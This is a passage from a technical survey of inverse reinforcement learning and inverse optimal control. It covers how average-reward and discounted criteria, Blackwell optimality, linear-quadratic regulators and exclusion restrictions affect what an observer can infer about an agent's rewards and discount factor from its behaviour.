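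To correct the formula, we require zero shortfall only for actions the agent takes in states to which it keeps returning. If we average the formula over a long run, the h terms cancel, and the policy's average reward equals g minus its average shortfall. Shortfalls confined to an initial period don't affect this average. Rewards in states the agent eventually leaves for good may therefore be unconstrained, and so may its behaviour there. If there were two roads to state 2, one with reward 0 and the other with reward −1,000,000, an average-optimal agent could take either, so an observer could not infer anything about the roads' rewards from its choice.

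The two-state world also shows why g may need to depend on the starting state. The agent can't leave state 2, so this environment is not communicating. If x is greater than z, the best average is x from state 1 and z from state 2. Otherwise, the best average is z from both states, and the formula applies.

Another difficulty is that a policy's average reward can jump when the policy changes only slightly, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. If the agent goes with probability 0.001 on each step, its long-run average reward is z, and its policy is optimal when z ≥ x. If it never goes, its average is x, and its policy is optimal when x ≥ z. These policies are hard to tell apart, because an agent that goes with probability 0.001 still has a 37 per cent chance of staying for 1,000 steps in a row. An observer who estimates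 the policy from a finite record could therefore get the agent's preference between the two states backwards.

### From discounted to time-averaged occupancies

Occupancy measures show how these early rewards drop out. Multiplying the discounted occupancies by 1 − γ makes them sum to 1, and the start distribution's term in the flow equation becomes (1 − γ)μ0. If the agent goes to state 2 at once, going has a share of 1 − γ and state 2 has a share of γ. The share of going falls from 0.1 at γ = 0.9 to 0.01 at γ = 0.99, and tends to zero as γ tends to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for finite environments. As γ tends to 1, the unnormalised occupancy of a state approaches a finite limit if the agent eventually leaves it for good, but grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) if the agent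 keeps revisiting it. After normalisation, only the states the agent keeps revisiting have a positive share in the limit.

Setting γ = 1 removes μ0 from the flow equation and leaves a balance condition, under which the agent enters each state as often as it leaves it. Gaitsgory, Parkinson and Shvartsman (2017), in *Linear Programming Formulations of Deterministic Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems*, study this limit for deterministic systems with continuous states. They prove that the lowest discounted cost, multiplied by 1 − γ, and the lowest average cost over a growing finite horizon both converge to the lowest cost among balanced occupancies, as long as the controller can also choose its starting state. This condition matters because the balance equation no longer contains the starting state. In the two-state world, spending all one's time in state 1 is balanced, but an agent that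 starts in state 2 can't do it. An observer who tests a reward against every balanced occupancy may therefore reject behaviour that was optimal from the agent's actual starting state.

Average reward and discounted return are also linked exactly at any discount factor. Suppose the environment sends the agent back to its starting state with probability 1 − γ on each step. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses the fact that a policy's average reward in this environment is 1 − γ times its discounted return in the original one. In the two-state world at γ = 0.9, going at once earns a discounted return of 18. With resets, the agent collects an average of 18 between resets, which are 10 steps apart on average, so it earns 1.8 per step. An agent that discounts therefore ranks these policies in the same way as one that maximises its average reward and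 expects such resets.

When the start distribution is stationary under the policy, the occupancies do not depend on the discount factor. The probability of being in each state is the same at every time, so any weighted average over time gives the same answer. In the flow equation, (1 − γ)μ0 + γμ0 = μ0 for every γ. In the two-state world, a share of 0.1 for going implies that the shares were computed at γ = 0.9, but γ cannot be recovered from shares computed from a stationary start.

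### When the discount factor stops mattering

In 1962 David Blackwell proved that every finite decision problem has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. It exists because the value of a policy that doesn't change over time is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. Two such values are therefore either always equal or equal at only finitely many discount factors. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so above some discount factor below 1 their ranking never changes.

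Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. This threshold can be higher than the discount factor from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, an agent chooses once between three actions, with discounted returns of 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², and receives nothing after the first few steps. The first action is optimal up to γ = 0.25 and again from γ = 0.5, but the third action ties with it at γ = 0.75, so the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75. All three actions have a long-run average reward of zero, so an agent that maximised only the average could choose any of them.

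They also show that two policies can alternate as the optimal one over any number of separate ranges of γ, if the environment has enough states. So even when the reward is known, observing a policy may narrow γ to several disconnected intervals instead of one.

Above the threshold, a strictly optimal agent's behaviour gives no further information about γ. An entropy-regularised agent has no such threshold, and its probability of going keeps changing with γ. With rewards (1, 0, 2) and λ = 1, that probability is 0.575 at γ = 0.9 and 0.626 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 0.632 as γ tends to 1.

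An observer cannot safely replace an average-reward problem with a discounted one at a fixed γ such as 0.99, because the threshold γ must exceed depends on the unknown reward. If staying gives a reward of 1, state 2 gives 2 and going gives −c, the threshold is (1 + c)/(2 + c), which is 0.5 when c is 0 and about 0.999999 when c is a million. Nor does either the average-reward or the discounted consistent set contain the other. Suppose the agent goes, and list the rewards for staying, going and state 2 in that order. The rewards (1, −1000, 2) are consistent with maximising the average but not with discounting at 0.99. The rewards (1, 1000, 0) are consistent with discounting at 0.99 but not with maximising the average, because the agent collects the 1000 only once.

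An observer who can limit the possible rewards in advance can do better. Suppose there are n states, all rewards are whole numbers between −W and W, and all transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. Allamigeon and colleagues prove that the threshold γ* then satisfies

(1 − γ*)/γ* ≥ 1 / [4W·M^(n−1)·C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋)]

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. They prove this for two-player games in which one player controls each state, and an ordinary decision problem is the case with one player. The result improves on the bounds in Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*. Applying the successive bounds to the two-state world with n = 2, W = 2 and M = 1 shows how much they have tightened:

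| Source | Discount factor that is guaranteed to be high enough |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | 0.999999995 |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 0.9965 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 0.96 |
| Actual threshold for rewards (1, 0, 2) | 0.5 |

The newest bound applies to every whole-number reward from −2 to 2 in this world, so an observer can test these rewards for Blackwell optimality using any γ above 0.96.

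The guarantee soon becomes impractical in larger environments. With 10 states, rewards up to 10 and probabilities in tenths, the bound on 1 − γ is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Much of this difficulty is unavoidable, as an example from Allamigeon and colleagues shows. The agent can rest for zero reward, or accept a negative reward to try to reach a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. The attempt succeeds only after n − 1 successful steps in a row, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. Trying gives a higher long-run average reward, but with these numbers a discounting agent prefers it only if 1 − γ is less than about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The bound is about 1,000 times smaller than this threshold.

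These results also suggest a way to recover some of the information lost by averaging. A Blackwell-optimal agent first maximises g, then maximises h among policies with the same g, and uses further terms to settle any remaining ties. It would take the free road to state 2 rather than the one that costs a million. An observer who assumes Blackwell optimality can therefore require zero shortfall on every action the agent takes, including those in states it soon leaves, although rewards that produce exact ties need a further check.

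Blackwell's argument relies on there being finitely many policies. For infinite state spaces, *Stochastic Optimal Policies When the Discount Rate Vanishes* (Nishimura and Stachurski, 2006) builds on a result by Prajit Dutta. If discounted-optimal policies converge as γ tends to 1, and differences in value between states stay bounded, the limiting policy maximises the long-run average reward. To check the second condition, Nishimura and Stachurski run two copies of the system from different states and wait until the copy with the better start is no longer ahead in value. The initial difference in value is at most twice the largest absolute reward times the expected wait. They apply this to a model of economic growth in which people save more as they become more patient, and show that the limiting savings rule is average-optimal when utility and output are suitably bounded.

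### Estimating rewards from long-run behaviour

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (2023) presents a maximum-entropy method for a single agent whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to large populations. In a mean-field game, each agent responds to the distribution of the population over states rather than to particular individuals. In a stationary equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given that distribution, and the distribution stays the same when everyone follows the policy.

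The method assumes that the observer knows the equilibrium distribution and the long-run average of each feature. It selects the highest-entropy policy among those that preserve this distribution and match these averages. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, this is a convex problem that gradient descent can solve with a constant step size. For a much more flexible class of reward functions, Alkır and colleagues instead maximise the likelihood of the observed behaviour.

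The second version repeatedly solves an entropy-regularised Bellman equation. With discounting, each pass through the equation multiplies any error by at most γ, but without discounting, a constant error in h never shrinks. Alkır and colleagues get around this by assuming that every action, in every state, leads to a fixed distribution ν with probability at least ε. Subtracting εν from the transition probabilities leaves weights that sum to 1 − ε, so each pass multiplies the error by at most 1 − ε. The shared chance of moving to ν works like the random resets described above, and 1 − ε acts as a discount factor.

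The method also requires that, under every policy, the share of time spent in each state settles to a value that doesn't depend on the starting state. One long record is then enough to estimate the averages. The two-state world doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent that always stays never leaves the state it started in.

In two simulations, one of malware spreading through a network and one of consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched those of the simulated experts. This shows that the method can reproduce behaviour, but it doesn't show that the recovered rewards are correct.

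*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) presents a discounted version of the method in which the population starts in its stationary distribution. Every discounted total in the paper's original formulation therefore equals the corresponding long-run average divided by 1 − γ. This applies to both the matched features and the maximised entropy, so with the same features and population data, the discounted and average-reward problems have the same solution, whatever γ the observer assumes.

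## Recovering quadratic costs from linear controllers

In control problems, states and controls are often continuous quantities, such as the angle of a pendulum and the torque of a motor. If the system is linear and the cost is quadratic, one matrix describes the whole policy and the value function is quadratic. An observer can then solve small inverse problems by hand.

### The linear-quadratic regulator

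A linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, controls a system whose next state is x′ = Ax + Bu. Here x is a list of n state variables, u is a list of m controls, and A and B are known matrices. The controller minimises the sum over time of

xᵀQx + uᵀRu

where ᵀ turns a column into a row. The symmetric matrix Q sets the cost of being away from zero, and R sets the cost of using the controls. In a standard cost, Q never makes the cost of a state negative, and R makes every non-zero control costly.

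The lowest remaining cost from state x is also quadratic, V(x) = xᵀPx. On an infinite horizon without discounting, the Bellman equation becomes the Riccati equation:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

The optimal control is u = −Kx, with feedback gain K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

For example, a system with one state and one control might have x′ = x + u and cost qx² + u². The weight on u² can be 1 because only the ratio of the two weights affects behaviour. The equations reduce to P = q + K and K = P/(1 + P). A gain of K = 0.5, which halves the state at every step, implies P = 1, so q = 0.5.

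### Which gains are optimal

Kalman worked out which linear controllers are optimal for some standard cost. His theorem covers continuous time, a single control and a controllable system, meaning one that the controller can steer from any state to any other. A stabilising gain, which brings the state back to zero, is then optimal for some standard cost exactly when

|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω.

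Suppose the state follows dx/dt = x + u, so that it drifts away from zero without control. Any gain above 1 stabilises this system, but Kalman's condition requires a gain of at least 2. A gain of 1.5 would need q = K² − 2K = −0.75, which is a negative cost for being away from zero.

The discrete system x′ = x + u has a similar restriction. Every gain between 0 and 2 stabilises it, but only those below 1 are optimal for a standard cost. For example, a gain of 1.5 takes the state from x to −0.5x, while a gain of 0.5 takes it to 0.5x, which is equally far from zero, using a third as much control. The larger gain therefore can't be optimal if the cost penalises control.

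*Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (Nguyen and Dao, 2026) gives an example with two state variables. Without control, each variable halves at every step. The control acts only on the first, and the controller sets u = −0.25x₂. The state returns to zero, but this controller isn't optimal for any standard cost. It doesn't react to x₁, which would be optimal only if the size of x₁ had no effect on future costs. But then using the control to change x₁ would add a control cost without reducing future costs.

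Nguyen and Dao allow a cross term between state and control, 2xᵀNᵀu, which makes every stabilising gain optimal for some cost. For example, a gain K is optimal for the cost |u + Kx|², which is zero when u = −Kx and positive otherwise. For a gain of 1.5 in x′ = x + u, this cost is 2.25x² + 3xu + u². Nguyen and Dao's proof constructs a different cost and lets R be any positive matrix, but R has to be large enough. Otherwise the cost can become negative, and letting the state grow could lower the total cost.

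Nguyen and Dao want the cross term so that a machine can copy an expert's motion even when its dynamics differ slightly from the expert's. But with the cross term, the class of costs can explain every stabilising gain, so an observer can't use such a gain to test it. The cost |u + Kx|² also only restates the observed policy, like the bonus reward for the two-state world.

When K is known, an observer can search for standard costs with a convex solver, because the conditions are linear in P and Q:

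- P = Q + KᵀRK + (A − BK)ᵀP(A − BK)
- (R + BᵀPB)K = BᵀPA

In a relaxed version of the first condition, Nguyen and Dao move the last two terms to the left-hand side but print a plus sign before them instead of a minus. In the scalar example with K = 0.5 and P = 1, this misprint would give q = 1.5 instead of 0.5. Their final algorithms don't use that expression.

### Discounting changes the system

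Suppose the controller discounts its costs by γ. Define x̃ₜ = γ^(t/2)xₜ and ũₜ = γ^(t/2)uₜ. The discounted cost is then the undiscounted sum of x̃ᵀQx̃ + ũᵀRũ, and the dynamics become

x̃ₜ₊₁ = √γA x̃ₜ + √γB ũₜ

The rule u = −Kx is the same as ũ = −Kx̃. A discounting controller therefore uses the same gain as an undiscounted controller of a system with matrices √γA and √γB.

A controller can therefore be optimal without stabilising the real system. For x′ = 1.2x + u, cost 0.1x² + u² and γ = 0.5, the optimal gain is 0.144, and the state grows by about 6 per cent at every step even though the rescaled state shrinks. An observer who assumed no discounting would wrongly conclude that no standard cost explains this controller.

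For x′ = x + u, the discounted equations are P = q + K and K = γP/(1 + γP), so

q = K/[γ(1 − K)] − K

An observed gain of 0.5 gives a state cost weight of q = 1/γ − 0.5, which is 0.5 at γ = 1, 0.61 at γ = 0.9 and 1.5 at γ = 0.5. Heavier discounting requires a larger q to produce the same gain, so the gain alone can't determine γ.

Given γ, the answer is unique only because of the form assumed for the cost. Written for costs, the general formula for the consistent set gives

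Px² − γP(x + u)² + S(u + Kx)²

where the last term is the shortfall and S is positive. The observer could choose both P and S. Requiring no cross term gives SK = γP, and requiring a weight of 1 on u² gives S − γP = 1. These two requirements determine P and S.

The choice of γ matters if the controller later plans less far ahead. With two stages left and no terminal cost, the gain is γq/(1 + γq). Under the three explanations of the gain of 0.5, this gives 0.33, 0.35 and 0.43. The gain would stay at 0.5 for a copied policy or a controller with the cost (u + 0.5x)².

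### Three stages reveal the discount factor

On a finite horizon the gain changes as the end approaches, which supplies more equations. Let the controller of x′ = x + u act at three stages, with no terminal cost. Its last gain K₂ is zero, because the final control costs something and can't reduce any later cost. The other two satisfy

- K₁/(1 − K₁) = γq
- K₀/(1 − K₀) = γ(q + K₁)

The middle gain can't separate γ from q, but the first one can:

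| γ | q | First gain K₀ | Middle gain K₁ | Last gain K₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4545 | 0.3333 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3333 | 0 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves γK₁, so

γ = [K₀/(1 − K₀) − K₁/(1 − K₁)]/K₁

and then q = K₁/[γ(1 − K₁)]. Two gains therefore determine both unknowns, as long as K₁ isn't zero.

The estimate of γ is sensitive to errors. In the first row of the table, misreading K₀ by 0.01 changes the inferred γ by about 0.1. Observing a longer task adds earlier gains, but they don't help much. At γ = 1 and q = 0.5, the gains with three, four and five steps left are 0.455, 0.488 and 0.497. Because the gains soon settle near 0.5, each new equation then nearly repeats the previous one.

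### When a finite horizon gives a unique cost

With several state variables, Q contains n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers. Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove that the full sequence of gains determines all of them under these conditions:

- The horizon has at least n + 1 decisions.
- R is the identity matrix, and there is no terminal cost.
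- The system is controllable, A is invertible and no control is redundant, meaning that B has full column rank.

Suppose two matrices, Q and Q + ΔQ, produced the same gains. The proof shows that their value matrices would differ at each step by some ΔP with BᵀΔP = 0. At the last decision, ΔP = ΔQ, so BᵀΔQ = 0. One step earlier, ΔP = AᵀΔQA + ΔQ, which gives BᵀAᵀΔQ = 0, and each further step back adds another power of A. In a controllable system, the columns of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B span all n dimensions, so ΔQ must be zero.

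The theorem is stated without discounting, but it holds for any known γ above zero. Multiplying A and B by √γ preserves every condition.

An observer who has only recorded trajectories needs them to be varied enough to determine Q. Each trajectory supplies one linear equation in Q for each control at each decision before the last. Zhang and colleagues show that Q is unique if these equations have full rank, which requires at least n(n + 1)/2 of them. If more than one matrix satisfies the equations, the requirement that Q never give a negative cost may still rule out all but one. This can happen only if the true Q gives some non-zero state a cost of zero, since otherwise the observer could change Q slightly in any direction the equations allow without making any cost negative.

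*Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022) extends the result to costs that may be negative and may contain a linear term, which lets the controller aim for a point other than zero. The terminal cost equals the running state cost, so no demonstration needs more than n decisions. The paper again assumes R = I, a controllable system, an invertible A and a B of full column rank. The horizon may vary between demonstrations if the longest one occurs with positive probability. The starting states must cover every direction.

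A state cost can be negative only if the control problem still has a solution. For x′ = x + u, suppose q = −0.4, so that states further from zero have a lower state cost. With one decision, the optimal controller moves the state further from zero by two thirds of its current distance. With two decisions, ever larger controls can lower the total cost without limit, so no optimal controller exists.

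### What an average cost leaves open

If the task never ends, the gain is constant and much of this information disappears. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) shows that Q is then generally not identifiable, even when R = I. Another Q gives the same controller exactly when some non-zero symmetric matrix ΔP satisfies BᵀΔP = 0 and both P + ΔP and Q + ΔP − AᵀΔPA are positive semidefinite.

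Their example is equivalent to a cart with position p and velocity v. At each step p′ = p + v and v′ = v + u, and the true cost is p² + u². Adding α(2pv + v²), with α between 0 and 1, increases the cost by α(p′² − p²), because p′² = p² + 2pv + v². Summed over time, this term is α times the difference between the squared final and initial positions, which has no effect on the long-run average. At α = 1, the cost penalises the next position instead of the current one, and the controller's behaviour doesn't reveal which of the two costs it is minimising.

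This is potential shaping. Shaping a standard cost generally introduces a cross term between state and control, which would reveal the shaping. No cross term appears here because the control can't affect the next position, only the one after that. In matrix form, this condition is BᵀΔP = 0. If B is square and invertible, as in x′ = x + u, ΔP must be zero. If there are fewer controls than state variables and Q makes every non-zero state costly, some small non-zero ΔP always gives a different valid cost with the same optimal controller. Discounting over an infinite horizon doesn't remove this ambiguity.

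If there is no terminal cost, an observer who knows when the task ends can tell whether a cart's cost function penalises its current position or its next one. If it penalises the current position, the optimal controller sets the last two controls to zero, because they could only affect the position after the task has ended. If it penalises the next position, only the last control is zero. An observer who doesn't know when the task ends can't use this difference.

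Zhang and Ringh chose the average cost partly because each extra step in a finite horizon adds unknown gains, which makes long horizons computationally demanding to fit. Their convex method's estimate of the controller's gain converges to the true gain as noisy data accumulate, but the method recovers only one of the costs that produce that gain.

### Measuring how nearly two costs agree

Uniqueness doesn't help much if very different costs produce almost the same gains. In *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, Yu and Ni (2026) introduce an index that measures this problem. They fix the overall scale through the sum of R's diagonal entries and let the terminal cost be a known multiple of Q. They change Q and R together by a total of one unit while keeping the scale and the observed gain K(t) fixed, which can violate the optimality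 condition BᵀP(t) = RK(t). The index is the smallest violation, measured over the whole horizon, that any such change can cause.

Q and R are unique if the index is positive. They are not unique if the index is zero and Q makes every non-zero state costly. As a positive index shrinks towards zero, the bounds on the error in the estimated weights grow.

For the system dx/dt = u with no terminal cost, R = 1 and Q = 1, the index over a short horizon T is about √(T³/3), which is 0.018 at T = 0.1. The cost is unique, but control action has so little time to reduce it that the controller barely acts, and small errors in the measured gain become large errors in Q.

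Yu and Ni also allow the system to be unknown, which requires a gain that changes over time. If the gain were always 2 and the observed motion followed dx/dt = −x, the system could be either dx/dt = x + u or dx/dt = 3x + 2u. A change in the gain would distinguish them, because it would affect the second system twice as much. With several controls, the gains must vary in enough different directions. Yu and Ni prove that this variation, together with a positive index for the costs and starting states that cover every direction, determines both the system and its costs.

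### Controllers that keep replanning

Many practical controllers plan a fixed number of steps ahead, apply only the first control and then plan again. They never reach the later steps of a plan, so the observer sees the same gain at every step. In the three-stage example with γ = 1 and q = 0.5, the observer would see only the first gain, 0.4545, and never the middle gain, 0.3333.

*Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) works out how much an observer can learn about the cost from such a controller when the planning horizon is known. The gain contains mn numbers, so without linear terms in the cost, the observer can identify at most mn unknown weights. A linear term adds an offset to the control and raises the limit to m(n + 1). The observer also needs at least as many recorded control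 values as unknowns, counting each component of a control separately.

More observations don't always help. If the cost has no linear terms, a new state that is a weighted sum of earlier ones gives no new information, because the observer can already calculate the control there. If only the linear terms are unknown, one exact observation gives all the information about them that the controller can provide. Even then, the observer can't separate a linear cost on states from one on controls. For x′ = x + u and one-step planning, with linear costs ℓx′ and ru, the control depends on ℓ and r only through their sum.

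Every cost that reproduces the data also predicts the right control at any weighted sum of the observed states when there are no linear terms. This guarantee covers only the original planning horizon. Jin and colleagues tested shorter horizons in a simulation with two state variables and one control. The controller planned 10 steps ahead, and they recorded eight state-control pairs from a single run. They inferred Q, with R known, and used it to predict the first control at 1,000 new states when the controller planned only four or two steps ahead. The table gives the mean absolute error:

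| Recorded controls | Method | Four-step planning | Two-step planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Infer cost, assuming replanning | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Exact | Infer cost, assuming one fixed plan | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Exact | Copy the policy | 0.70 | 1.86 |
| 5% noise | Infer cost, assuming replanning | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 5% noise | Infer cost, assuming one fixed plan | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 5% noise | Copy the policy | 0.68 | 1.84 |

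With exact data, the copied policy matched the original controller perfectly at the original horizon, so its errors at shorter horizons measure how much the optimal controller changed with the horizon. Re-optimising the inferred cost removed nearly four fifths of that error. The results support inferring costs rather than copying policies, but they come from one system and one short run.

They also don't show that the method found the true cost. Q had three independent unknown entries and the gain had only two entries, so Q was not identifiable by Jin and colleagues' own condition. The inferred matrix differed from the true one, with a root summed squared error of 0.24. Other matrices would have fitted the original gain equally well but made different predictions at shorter horizons, and the data give no reason to prefer the one the optimiser reached.

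### Two controllers with different discount factors

A second controller with the same cost can replace the assumption that the cost has no cross term. Cao and colleagues prove this for one state variable, one control and an entropy-regularised agent with known λ. The next state is

s′ = μ̄ + μ_s s + μ_a a + (σ̄ + σ_s s + σ_a a)Z

where a is the control and Z is random noise with mean zero and variance 1. The reward can be any quadratic function of s and a. The optimal policy draws a from a normal distribution whose mean is linear in s.

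Their Theorem 6 is the quadratic version of the formula for the consistent set. The observer can choose any quadratic value function β₂s² + β₁s + β₀, which leaves two numbers free apart from the constant. The choice of β₂ moves the weights on s², sa and a² along a line with direction

(γ(μ_s² + σ_s²) − 1, 2γ(μ_sμ_a + σ_sσ_a), γ(μ_a² + σ_a²))

and β₁ moves the weights on s and a along a line with direction (γμ_s − 1, γμ_a).

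The paper prints γμ_s + 1 in the last expression, which is a sign error. For v(s) = β₁s, the shaping term v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is

β₁s − γβ₁(μ̄ + μ_s s + μ_a a) = −β₁[(γμ_s − 1)s + γμ_a a] − γβ₁μ̄

According to Theorem 7, the behaviour of two agents with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant exactly when neither pair of corresponding lines is parallel. With the sign corrected, different discount factors still ensure this if the control affects the average next state (μ_a ≠ 0), a condition the paper omits. If μ_a were zero, the control could change only the spread of the next state, and neither agent's behaviour would reveal a linear preference about the state.

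For example, let s′ = s + a plus constant noise, and let two agents share the reward −(s − 1)² − a², which penalises distance from 1 and use of the control. The average control is −0.414(s − 1) at γ = 0.5 and −0.588(s − 1) at γ = 0.9. Each policy alone is consistent with a line of quadratic weights. The two lines meet only at −1 for s², 0 for sa and −1 for a², so the observer can infer that there is no cross term rather than assume it.

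The sign error changes the recovered linear term. The corrected lines meet at 2s, which is the linear term in −(s − 1)². The printed formula would give about −6.0s − 0.8a, implying a target state near −3 rather than 1.

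## When the discount factor is unknown or assumed wrongly

Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows γ. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) reports that researchers usually fix γ at a plausible value such as 0.95, or choose a form for the reward that happens to determine it. Neither practice is well supported, since estimates of how people discount vary widely between populations and kinds of choice.

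### Every discount factor fits

If the reward can be any function of the state and action, a stationary policy on an infinite horizon gives no information about γ. The reward λ log π reproduces an entropy-regularised agent's policy at every γ, and a reward that gives a bonus for the observed actions does the same for a strictly optimal agent.

Abbring and Daljord credit this result to the economists John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). Economists usually sharpen it by picking one action in each state as a reference and setting its reward to zero, which removes the freedom to choose the value function v. Exactly one reward then fits the policy at each γ.

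In the two-state world, suppose that staying in state 1 and remaining in state 2 both earn zero reward, and that an agent with λ = 1 goes with probability 0.8. The reward for going must then be 1.61/(1 − γ) − 0.22, which is 1.4 for an agent that ignores the future (γ = 0), 3.0 at γ = 0.5 and 15.9 at γ = 0.9. A more patient agent needs a larger reward for going because it gives up more by leaving a state where it could still choose.

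The problem also arises when several agents interact. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, list identifying the discount factor among the difficulties that models of competing firms share with other models of forward-looking behaviour.

### One equation for the discount factor

To learn γ, the observer must already know something about the reward. Researchers often look for circumstances that change an agent's expected future rewards without changing its current reward. For example, news about the quality of next year's games doesn't affect how much someone would enjoy a games console now. If that news changes their decision about whether to buy the console, they must give some weight to the future.

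Abbring and Daljord turn this idea into an equation. Call the reference action a₀. Setting its reward to zero in the formula for the consistent set gives

v(s) = −λ log π(a₀|s) + γE[v(s′)|s,a₀]

The observer knows everything here except v and γ, and can solve for v at any γ below 1. Let G(s) be the expected value of the next state after action a, minus the expected value of the next state after a₀. The reward for a is then

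r(s,a) = λ log[π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)] − γG(s)

Now suppose the observer has reason to believe that a earns the same reward in two states, s₁ and s₂. Economists call this an exclusion restriction, because it excludes the difference between the two states from the current reward. Equating the two rewards gives

λ log[π(a|s₁)/π(a₀|s₁)] − λ log[π(a|s₂)/π(a₀|s₂)] = γ[G(s₁) − G(s₂)]

The left-hand side is the observed change in behaviour. The right-hand side depends on γ and on known quantities.

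For example, a shopkeeper with λ = 1 decides each month whether to stay open or close for good, and closing is the reference action. The shop earns nothing after it closes, so any state in which it is open has value −log π(close). This month's profit is the same whether the forecast is good or bad. A good forecast leads to a boom next month, when the shopkeeper would close with probability 0.1, and a bad one leads to a slump, when the shopkeeper would close with probability 0.5. The boom is therefore worth 2.30 and the slump 0.69, a difference of 1.61.

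Suppose the shopkeeper stays open half the time after a bad forecast and 81 per cent of the time after a good one. The log-odds of staying open differ by 1.45, so γ = 1.45/1.61 = 0.9. If the shopkeeper stayed open 69 per cent of the time after a good forecast, γ would be 0.5. If the figure were 90 per cent, γ would have to be 1.37. No discount factor below 1 would fit, so the observer would have to give up one of the assumptions. The observer could not test the assumptions this way without the exclusion restriction.

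The inferred discount factor also depends on the reward assumed for the reference action. Suppose the shopkeeper could sell the premises on closing, for 0.5 more in a boom than in a slump. The two states next month would then differ in value by 2.11, and the same behaviour would imply γ = 0.69. Abbring and Daljord show that their method still works if the observer knows how the reference reward varies from state to state, which can't be learned from behaviour alone. The method also requires knowing how random shocks or entropy affect choices. They cite a result by Norets and Tang that every discount factor becomes possible again if the distribution of the shocks is almost unrestricted.

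### Why two discount factors can solve the equation

The shopkeeper's problem has a unique answer because closing makes the value of each state independent of γ. In general G also depends on γ, and the equation can have several solutions. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, with three states and two actions, the agent takes action a 50 per cent of the time in state 1 and 49 per cent of the time in state 2, so the left-hand side is 0.04. Both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 fit, because G(s₁) − G(s₂) is about 0.12 at the first value and about 0.04 at the second. The observed behaviour could therefore come from an agent who gives little weight to a large difference in prospects or from one who gives more weight to a smaller difference.

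The difference shrinks in this example because two effects oppose each other. Relative to the reference action, a is less likely to lead to state 3, the least valuable state, when taken in state 1 than when taken in state 2. But a is also more likely than the reference action to move the agent out of state 1, which is slightly better than state 2. The agent usually stays where it is under the reference action, so the small advantage of being in state 1 lasts for many steps and matters more to a patient agent.

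Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a different restriction that makes the equation linear in γ. It compares taking a and then a₀ with taking a₀ twice, choosing optimally afterwards in both cases. γ is unique if the difference in value between these two plans, apart from a term the observer can compute, is the same in both states. In the example, γ would be 0.31. Abbring and Daljord object that this condition mixes current rewards with future values, so it is hard to say when it would hold. They add that applied researchers often cite it as if it restricted only the current reward.

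With a restriction on the current reward, they prove that only finitely many discount factors below any fixed limit short of 1 can fit. This is because the right-hand side is a power series in γ, and a non-constant power series can't take the same value at infinitely many points that cluster around a point inside its range of convergence. The theorem also requires either that the observed log-odds differ between the two states or that changing γ near zero changes the right-hand side. If neither holds, the equation might be true for every γ.

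The equation has fewer solutions when the effect of a choice wears off. Suppose that after either a or a₀, taking the reference action ρ more times leads to the same distribution of states. The equation is then a polynomial of degree at most ρ, so it has at most ρ solutions. ρ is 1 for decisions to stop for good, such as closing the shop, or to start afresh, such as replacing an engine.

Several exclusion restrictions give several equations, and the true γ must solve them all. A reward that stays constant over a finite horizon also supplies such restrictions, because it equates rewards at different steps. This is why two gains were enough to determine a linear controller's discount factor. In the earlier finite-horizon example, the probabilities that the entropy-regularised agent goes when one or two steps are left fit any γ above zero, but the probability with three steps left, 0.497, fits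 only γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.5 it would be 0.456, a difference of only about 0.04, so an observer would need a lot of data to measure γ this way.

### What concavity rules out

In models of saving and investment, the state x is a stock of capital, and the agent chooses next year's stock y directly. Economists usually restrict the reward U(x,y) in another way in these models, by assuming it is concave, so the average of two plans earns at least the average of their rewards. The policy is a function h, with y = h(x).

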